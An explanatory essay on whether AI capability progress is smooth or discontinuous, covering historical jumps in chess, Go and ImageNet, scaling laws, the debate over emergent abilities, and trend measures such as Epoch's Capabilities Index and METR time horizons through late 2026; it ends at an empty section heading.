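At a rate of one large jump per thousand years, a single measure of AI has about a 1% chance of a large jump in the next decade. If there were a hundred measures and they behaved independently, the chance that at least one would jump in that decade would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Real AI measures tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower, but a technology with many measures is still much more likely to jump on at least one of them than on any particular one. A forecast therefore has to specify whether it is about any measure of AI or a particular one that matters.

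The yearly rate is also a poor guide to a fast-moving field, because it includes centuries in which little happened. If AI still has much progress to make and will make it within a few decades, the 14% figure is probably more relevant. That is still a minority of progress, and the choice of cases probably inflates the figure, but it is hard to reconcile with the "extremely low base rate" that AI Impacts uses in its argument about AI.

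Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to achieve in fast-moving fields. Explosives took about five hundred years to double in power, so an explosive twice as powerful as the last would have been a jump of about five hundred years. A measure that doubles every year would have to reach about a thousand times its expected value to be ten years ahead. AI could therefore make very large jumps without producing what AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity.

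Yudkowsky also objects to using history this way because, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. For example, transatlantic flight seems predictable to someone who plots the range of aeroplanes, but someone in 1910 who followed the record for crossing the ocean would have been tracking ships.

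### Chess, Go and image recognition

The record of AI progress before language models is unusually good in chess, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984 by playing them against each other. It uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four.

The best program's rating rose in nearly a straight line until 2018. The largest departure was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts attributes it partly to faster computers, which the association introduced just as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about forty years after the first complete chess program, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates to around 1957. The match made headlines because a machine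 had passed the best human, but the ratings show no jump of ten or more years' progress around that time.

Progress in Go looks more abrupt. In 2015 the best programs before DeepMind's AlphaGo still played at amateur level, and Silver and Hassabis (2016) report in *AlphaGo* that experts thought a program that could beat an elite professional was at least ten years away. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it could search far fewer continuations. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015.

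In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues rated AlphaGo at 2,890 on a single machine with eight graphics chips, and the best rival program, Crazy Stone, at 1,929. They equate 230 points with roughly one amateur rank. If Go programs had been gaining about one rank a year, AlphaGo was about four years ahead. With only one graphics chip, its rating fell to 2,181, or about one year ahead. The version that beat Fan Hui used 176 graphics chips and was rated 3,140, or about five years ahead.

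*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) argues that much of the surprise at AlphaGo's victory came from comparing a program built by a large, well-equipped team with programs built by one or two people on modest computers. Brundage adds that other Go programs had also begun to improve quickly with neural networks in the months before the victory became public. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off.

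Yamashita's later *CGOS max rating graph* (2020) shows a big jump in ratings on the full-sized board in 2016, when programs on a public Go server began to use deep learning. But the server was closed from 2012 to 2015, so some of that jump may be progress that went unrecorded in those years. Yamashita found that programs were very hard to improve on the small board.

Progress certainly sped up after AlphaGo. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a world champion. Yet Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to superhuman play in 2017. Go programs therefore improved over decades, jumped ahead by perhaps a few years, and then improved faster. Nobody seems to have settled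 how much of the jump would remain after adjusting for hardware. According to nunosempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts listed this as a particularly important question.

Image recognition had a jump of about the same size. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual competition for programs that label photographs, with far fewer errors than its rivals. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that AlexNet was three years ahead of trend when progress is measured by the error rate, four years by its logarithm and six years by its reciprocal. All three results depend on a trend with only two earlier data points.

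srconstantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, calls deep learning a clear discontinuity in both image and speech recognition, but finds no such break in chess, Go or most language tasks. This is compatible with AI Impacts' figures for images, because srconstantin uses "discontinuity" for any visible break in a trend and AI Impacts requires ten years. On question answering, neural networks arrived in 2014 and did not clearly beat the best systems of the year before. A new method can thus cause a jump in one field and hardly affect the trend in another.

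AlexNet could not have met the ten-year standard on the plain error rate, even with a perfect score. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* puts the best error rate in 2010 at 28.2%, and by 2011 it had fallen to about 25.8%, a drop of 2.4 points. At that rate, being ten years ahead in 2012 would have required eleven years of progress, or 26.4 points, which is more than the entire remaining error. The same limit applies to any benchmark on which scores are rising fast enough to reach 100% within ten years. Many AI benchmarks are only a few years old and saturate quickly, so the absence of ten-year jumps on them is very little evidence that AI progress is smooth.

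## Experiments on how abilities appear as models are trained and enlarged

Historical records show only what people happened to build and measure. In a training experiment, researchers can make a series of models that differ only in size, or save copies of one model as it trains, and see how abilities change from one to the next. Such experiments have found that models improve very smoothly at predicting text but gain some abilities abruptly, two results that seem to conflict.

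### Smooth improvement at predicting text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and researchers score it by its loss:

*loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)*

A model that gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

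Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (mostly weights) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The average loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, as long as the other two were not in short supply. For parameters, the formula was

*loss = (constant ÷ number of parameters)^0.076*

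Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size. For compute the exponent was 0.050, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. These relationships are straight lines on logarithmic scales, and some held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. The lines must flatten eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly.

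These "scaling laws" let developers forecast a model's loss before they pay to train it. But customers pay for what a model can do, and they can't tell from a 5% reduction in loss whether it can now add up an invoice.

### The emergent abilities of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which small models scored close to chance and larger ones scored far above it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

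Arithmetic was the standard example. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%, according to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. Wei and colleagues gave the scale at which each ability first appeared, including these:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
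|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
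| Judging what a word means in context | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

GPT-3's developers had misinterpreted their result on the last of these tests. Their largest model did no better than chance, and they suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's researchers later passed the test with a much larger model of similar design. The list of such cases soon grew. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* includes 67 from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and 51 from MMLU.

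Wei and colleagues pointed out that an ability's threshold is not fixed, because better training data can lower it. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, with less training compute. The graphs also had gaps. The GPT-3 family had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could tell whether its addition score jumped at some point in that range or rose steeply across all of it.

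### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produced most of these jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of right digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
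|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55. If accuracy per digit rises steadily as models grow, the score for whole answers will stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. The same arithmetic applies to a ten-step job in which any error ruins the result.

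A test with few questions makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 200-question test about four times in five, and so appear to lack the ability.

Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model usually gets full marks for a question if it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. With four options, raising that probability from 24% to 26% can turn a zero into a full mark, although the model has barely changed.

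Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. The jump became a smooth rise when they scored the same outputs by how many digits were wrong. When they still required every digit to be right but asked many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also made image models that improved smoothly seem to acquire an ability suddenly, by counting an image as correct only if the error was below a cut-off.

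They also found that two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench. This is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because its significance depends on how many of the tasks used those rules.

An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI concluded that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable". This goes well beyond the research. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities, and disputes only previously reported cases.

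The jump can matter even where the critique is right. An invoice total with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and people who pay for calculation generally need the whole figure. For them, exact match is the appropriate measure, and the ability does arrive quickly. The critique does affect whether the jump is predictable. A developer who tracks accuracy per digit might forecast it from much smaller models, but only roughly. Forecasting 95% accuracy per digit when the true figure is 90% is a small error, but for ten-digit answers it means predicting that 60% will be entirely correct when only 35% are.

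### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. In six of their BIG-Bench cases, the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even though their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because many of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require a long, exactly correct answer.

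Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested it more directly. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved copies along the way, and gave each copy 12 tests in English and Chinese. Models of different sizes performed about equally well once they had reached the same training loss. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and maths word problems, all three models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. (A loss of 2.2 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 11%.)

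For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can rise by any amount. This probability also stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. Another smooth measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, began to improve earlier. Du and colleagues argue, correctly, that this score can improve without the model getting better at picking the right answer. But this also means that the choice of smooth measure affects when progress seems to begin.

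After the threshold, the scores climbed gradually rather than jumping straight to competence. A simple forecast would still have failed, because extrapolating from the flat scores before the threshold would have predicted no progress.

Later reviews have mostly settled between the two positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the scoring rule explains some reported jumps, but that researchers also see sharp changes in smooth measures, in the loss on single examples and inside the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before calling an ability emergent, such as using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump. Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergent" itself, because in physics and biology emergence means that a system has a new organisation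 that allows a simpler description of it, and this need not happen suddenly.

### Sudden learning and delayed generalisation

Abilities can also appear abruptly as a model of fixed size is trained. Most language models are transformers, which contain many components called attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head gives a weight to every token so far and draws information mainly from those with high weights. Early in training, many heads spread their weights almost evenly, but for some tasks a head must learn to give high weights only to the few tokens that matter.

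*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated this step with an artificial task. A small transformer received 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on three particular input bits and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. The model had to learn which three mattered for each output. Its loss stayed flat for long periods, with sudden drops between them. The researchers traced one drop to two attention heads that had together learned to attend to the right inputs for one output bit.

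The long flat periods make sense because finding only some of the inputs doesn't improve accuracy. A model that has found two of the three still does no better than a coin toss, since the third decides the answer. The number of possible combinations also grows very fast, from 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16, to 12,870 ways to choose 8 from 16, to about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32. With 32 bits, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 training steps unless each output depended on a single input or on all of them.

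When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right inputs, learning became smooth and fast. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but a model with this help learned the task in under 1,000. The difficulty was in finding the relevant inputs, not in the calculation that followed.

Something similar happens in models that learn from ordinary text. Once the fragments "atten" and "tion" have appeared together in a text, a trained model will predict "tion" when "atten" appears again. This takes at least two attention heads. One records which token came before each token, and the other finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Neither head helps much with this alone. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 transformers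 by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, just as these pairs of heads formed.

"Grokking" is a different kind of sudden change, in which a model masters its training examples long before it can handle new ones. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes the original experiments, by Alethea Power and colleagues. The task was a version of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because the numbers start again after 12. The models trained on some of the possible sums and soon got nearly all of them right, but they did no better than chance on the sums the researchers had held back. After many more rounds of training on the same examples, they suddenly got the held-back sums right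 as well.

A common explanation is that the network can solve the training examples either by memorising a table or by learning the rule, and it memorises the table first. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, and if the rule needs smaller weights than the table, the penalty slowly shifts the network towards the rule. Hong and Hong report evidence that parts of the rule form gradually inside the network while the score on new examples is still flat, so examining the network's insides might make it possible to predict the jump in that score.

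Grokking may have little relevance to large language models, which are usually trained on too much text to memorise most of it. But Du and colleagues suggest that a model could have fully learned one pattern in its data, such as addition, while still far from mastering the rest.

### Many abrupt skills, one smooth total

If individual skills appear suddenly, the smooth scaling laws need an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge consists of a huge number of small, separate skills. It either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the *k*th most common skill helps with a share of the text proportional to

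*k*^−(*a* + 1)

where *a* is a positive constant. When the model has learned the first *n* skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones, and adding up their shares gives a total roughly proportional to

*n*^−*a*

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the size of the model, which produces a scaling law like the one Kaplan and colleagues found.

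Suppose *a* is 0.4. Learning ten times as many skills then cuts the avoidable loss by 60%. The thousandth skill is useful only about one sixteen-thousandth as often as the first, so learning it barely lowers the average loss, but it makes a previously useless model useful to a person who needs that skill.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial subtasks with frequencies that followed this pattern. As they enlarged the network or gave it more data, it learned the subtasks roughly in order from most common to rarest. Performance on each subtask improved sharply at a particular scale, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law.

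This shows that the mechanism can work, but real language models match the theory less closely. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, the loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many skills, each of which helps a little. One version of their theory also implies that if the exponent for parameters is 0.076, the exponent for data should be about 0.071, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data.

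Under the theory, progress on real jobs can be either gradual or sudden. If each new skill makes a report slightly better, quality will rise gradually. If a job requires a whole set of skills, the ability to do it will seem to appear all at once when the model learns the last one, as in Yudkowsky's example of the 20 insights.

### Luck in training

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one model of each size. But two training runs with identical settings can turn out differently, because the initial weights and the order of the training data are random. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much this matters by training small transformers hundreds of times. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

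At many model sizes, some models could handle the longer numbers and others largely failed, with few in between. The probability of success rose gradually with size, even where the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% chance of success, and that a model scores 90 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average scores would rise fairly steadily, from 9 to 27, 63 and 81. But a researcher who trained one model of each size would most likely see scores of 0, 0, 90 and 90, and might conclude that the ability emerges at the third size.

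The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, so the scoring rule had not created them. Models also had to reach a minimum size to succeed. One-layer models, however wide, never managed the longer numbers, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

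Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models from scratch many times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced some of the final weights with random ones, and trained 80 versions on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, versions of the smaller model again fell into two groups, one scoring close to 0% and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Versions of the larger model all scored around 25% or more. Much of this difference reflects whether a model had learned to reply with one of the four options, which is a real but modest skill compared with knowing the answers.

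### Bringing an ability out early

In a June 2026 study, Baherwani and colleagues connected this element of luck to attention. Besides their artificial tasks, they examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size they had ten training runs with different random starting weights, and saved copies from every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000 steps.

Baherwani and colleagues looked for four simple abilities. In one test, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. In the other tests, it had to repeat a word from earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They counted an ability as present when the model gave the correct token the highest probability, and found the earliest saved copy of the model that did this.

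The timing varied greatly between runs of the same size. Some of the smallest models never learned to repeat the numbers, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned sooner on average. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for most of the time before the ability appeared, then rose steeply between one saved copy and the next. A strict scoring rule cannot explain this steep rise, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

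At the same moment, several attention heads changed from spreading their weights almost evenly to concentrating them on particular tokens. To check whether this caused the new ability, the researchers ran the last copy that lacked it and the first copy that had it on the same prompt, then replaced one head's attention weights in the earlier copy with those from the later one. After testing every head this way, they selected up to 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token and replaced their weights together. This was enough to bring out the ability in the earlier copy and recover most of the later copy's performance.

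The experiment is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, because the rest of the earlier network could already do its part. But the ability appeared only one saved copy earlier, usually 1,000 steps or less than 1% of training. The researchers also had to take the weights from a model that already had the ability, so they could not have used this method to discover an ability that no model had learned.

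Each test also used a single prompt. The ability appeared at somewhat different times for different prompts of the same kind, so an average over many prompts would rise less abruptly. For the number-copying task in the 410-million-parameter models, the most important heads for two different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance. This suggests that the models used partly the same mechanism for different prompts.

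Changing a network's design can also change when an ability appears, without any increase in size. In the artificial tasks, models with more attention heads generally learned better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. A network that replaced attention with another way of combining tokens learned the 16-bit task about ten times faster, but did worse than a transformer on a different task.

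### From small models to frontier models

Researchers can train small models hundreds of times and alter their parts. In such experiments, they have found that learning can be abrupt even under smooth measures, that abrupt learning can depend on luck, and that at least some cases have an identifiable mechanism. Researchers can also use small models to predict some features of larger ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project that compared 25 collections of training text. With continuous measures, results on five benchmarks were over 80% predictable from models that used 0.01% of the larger models' compute. This helps developers choose training data, which is easier than predicting when a new ability will appear.

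Nobody knows how far the findings on luck and attention extend to frontier models. The largest models in the June 2026 study had about one four-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3, and Baherwani and colleagues call it an open question whether their results hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Larger models learned the simple abilities more reliably, so luck may hardly affect whether a frontier model can copy a sequence. It could still affect abilities that such a model can only barely learn. Developers rarely repeat their most expensive training runs, so they generally can't tell whether a surprising new ability came from the model's size or from a lucky run.

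Most of these experiments also cover only pre-training. Later training can bring out abilities that a model has but does not show. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who found that additional training on a task could reveal abilities in models that seemed too small to have them. An ability that has been forming for some time may therefore seem to arrive suddenly when developers find a way to bring it out.

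Finally, an ability that improves sharply between two model sizes may still improve gradually over time. If developers had slowly enlarged their models from 13 to 175 billion parameters, people might have watched three-digit addition improve over several years. But OpenAI trained both sizes for the same project, so the public saw them together.

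## Trends across many benchmarks

Most single benchmarks saturate too soon to show whether AI progress follows a steady trend across several years of releases. Two research groups have built measures that can track progress for longer than individual tests. Both show faster progress since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, along with a jump equal to less than a year of earlier progress.

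### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Old and new models have often not been tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch compares them using item response theory, a method schools use to compare students who sat different exams. If some models were tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is. Epoch can then compare models tested on only one of the two.

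The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch knows none of these values in advance, so it estimates them all together from the models' scores. It uses no information about release dates or training compute, so nothing in the method forces progress to look smooth over time.

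The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. The scale has no maximum, so it avoids the ceiling that made a ten-year jump impossible in image recognition.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

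| | WeirdML (*a* = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (*a* = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |
| Time this takes at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

The last row uses the recent pace of the best models. The same steady rise in ability would look gradual on WeirdML and abrupt on ARC-AGI.

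Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in heat, so claims that a model was a big leap or a small step are shaky. The ECI partly meets this objection, because each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor (about 1.23 for ARC-AGI). But that depends on the formula having the right shape, and equal steps in the odds need not be equal steps in usefulness. A straight line on the ECI therefore means steady progress on benchmarks, as this formula measures it.

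### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

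*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(log h − log t)))*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The formula is the same as the ECI's, except that the logarithm of task length replaces difficulty.

METR also reports the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), these 80% horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% chance on a one-hour task and, because the curve is symmetrical, a 20% chance on a 25-hour one. Someone who needs 80% reliability on five-hour tasks would have to wait for a bit more than two doublings, which takes about 16 months if horizons double every seven months and about nine months if they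 double every four.

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be the time an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. METR bases difficulty on how long a task takes people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Among tasks as long as an AI's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

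### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. An upward bend in the logarithm means that the time horizon is doubling faster.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a single straight line, a line that could bend once, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five steepened continuously, and the most extreme reached infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early AI models, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added the next model and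 repeated the process.

Three of the four measures had sped up. Across those three, the two separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

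This is better evidence for a change of pace than for a jump. On individual measures, several of the continuously steepening curves, which contain no jump, fit nearly as well as the two lines. The two-line option benefited from hindsight, since Epoch could divide the models by a feature already known to matter. Over the same few months, developers also used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing to answer each question, so the test can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of reasoning.

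In September 2026, Epoch AI measured the two lines again, using only models that set a new record for their type. The record for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In mid-September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the lines stood at 137.3 and 132.6. The gap gives the size of the jump:

(137.3 − 132.6) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.8 years

That is about nine months of progress at the old rate, a small fraction of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. Someone watching at the time could not have been sure that anything had changed. The best of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which was still within the 90% prediction range for the next record based on Epoch's older trend. The evidence became much clearer in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, more than eight points above the older trend line and well outside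 the range.

Since then, the faster pace has added far more to the gap than the initial jump did. By mid-November 2026, the reasoning line had reached 168, while the non-reasoning line would have reached about 146 if it had continued. The initial jump accounts for less than 5 points of that 22-point gap.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering models from December 2021 to December 2025, reached a somewhat different result. It found that the rate of progress on the ECI nearly doubled in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with no jump. But it could not have found a jump, because Epoch required the trend lines before and after the change to meet. If record scores jump in September and then rise faster, a continuous line has to start rising faster before then to reach the new level.

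The earlier data may also have dated one advance too early. In that data, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 and was dated May 2024. In the September 2026 data, the May version scores 127.2, and a version from September 2024 scores 132.7. Even without these problems, the date of the change in trend was uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The later test is more convincing because it allowed for both a bend and a jump in the trend.

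### GPT-4's year at the top

The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is a second candidate for a jump. According to Epoch AI, no model beat GPT-4's ECI score of 126.2 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. If one model had leapt ahead, one would expect a long period without a new record while the others caught up.

Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models was at 123.0 when GPT-4 appeared and did not reach GPT-4's score until September 2023, which puts GPT-4 about six months ahead of the trend. However, Epoch fitted the line to GPT-4 and later models, so it provides little evidence of what people could have expected before GPT-4's release.

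In Epoch AI's extended data, the record score rose from 104 in December 2021 to 118.6 in March 2022, when GPT-3.5 appeared, but those three months are too short a period to give a usable trend. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the record rose by 7.2 points in a year, slightly less than the average of 8.3 points a year that Epoch estimated for the whole period before April 2024. On this view, GPT-4 was a large step because it delivered about a year's worth of progress after a year without a new record, but it did not take the field far ahead of its trend.

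The scores are also too uncertain to settle the question. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 121.9, which would put it below the trend line instead of six months ahead. The interval for Claude 3 Opus is 122 to 129, so it may not have been the model that ended GPT-4's lead.

Time horizons are similarly ambiguous. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, the horizon was 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for a version of GPT-3.5, and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is about three doublings, which would take 22 months at one doubling every seven months, but the two models were first released only a year apart. By that measure, GPT-4 came about ten months ahead of trend. Measured from GPT-3's release in May 2020, however, the horizon doubled about five times in 34 months, which is almost exactly on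 trend. GPT-4 may have brought a jump of several months, but the evidence is much weaker than for reasoning models.

### The records of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record ECI score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new record.

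The reasoning trend that Epoch AI fitted in September, using records up to June, implies a score of about 168 for mid-November. The new models were therefore ahead by

(174 − 168) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months. This is a smaller discontinuity than the nine months for the first reasoning models, although in points it is larger, because a year of progress now means more than twice as many points.

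The new models' 6-point gap from the trend is unusual compared with past records, since none of the 13 records used to fit the trend was more than about 2 points away from it. It is less surprising given Epoch's 90% range for the next record, which ran from about 164 to 174 and put the new models right at its upper edge. That range is much wider than the scatter of past records, mainly because the scores themselves are uncertain.

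The comparison also mixes scores that Epoch calculated at different times. Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results come in, which can change old models' scores. In the earlier analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 data, they scored 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. At 14 points a year, one point equals nearly a month of progress, so the estimate of five months could easily be off by a month or two. A proper comparison would use the same version of the index for both the new scores and the trend. Epoch also says it may change the two models that fix the scale.

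The next few records should show what kind of change this was. If Claude Fable 5.2 arrived early and later models return to the old trend line, the record should be around 175 in May 2027. If it was a lasting jump and progress continues at 14 points a year, the record should be around 181. A score well above 181 would suggest that the pace had changed again. GPT-6 Astra's 169 was also above the trend, but by too little to be strong evidence that progress had already sped up again.

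### How time horizons outgrew their tests

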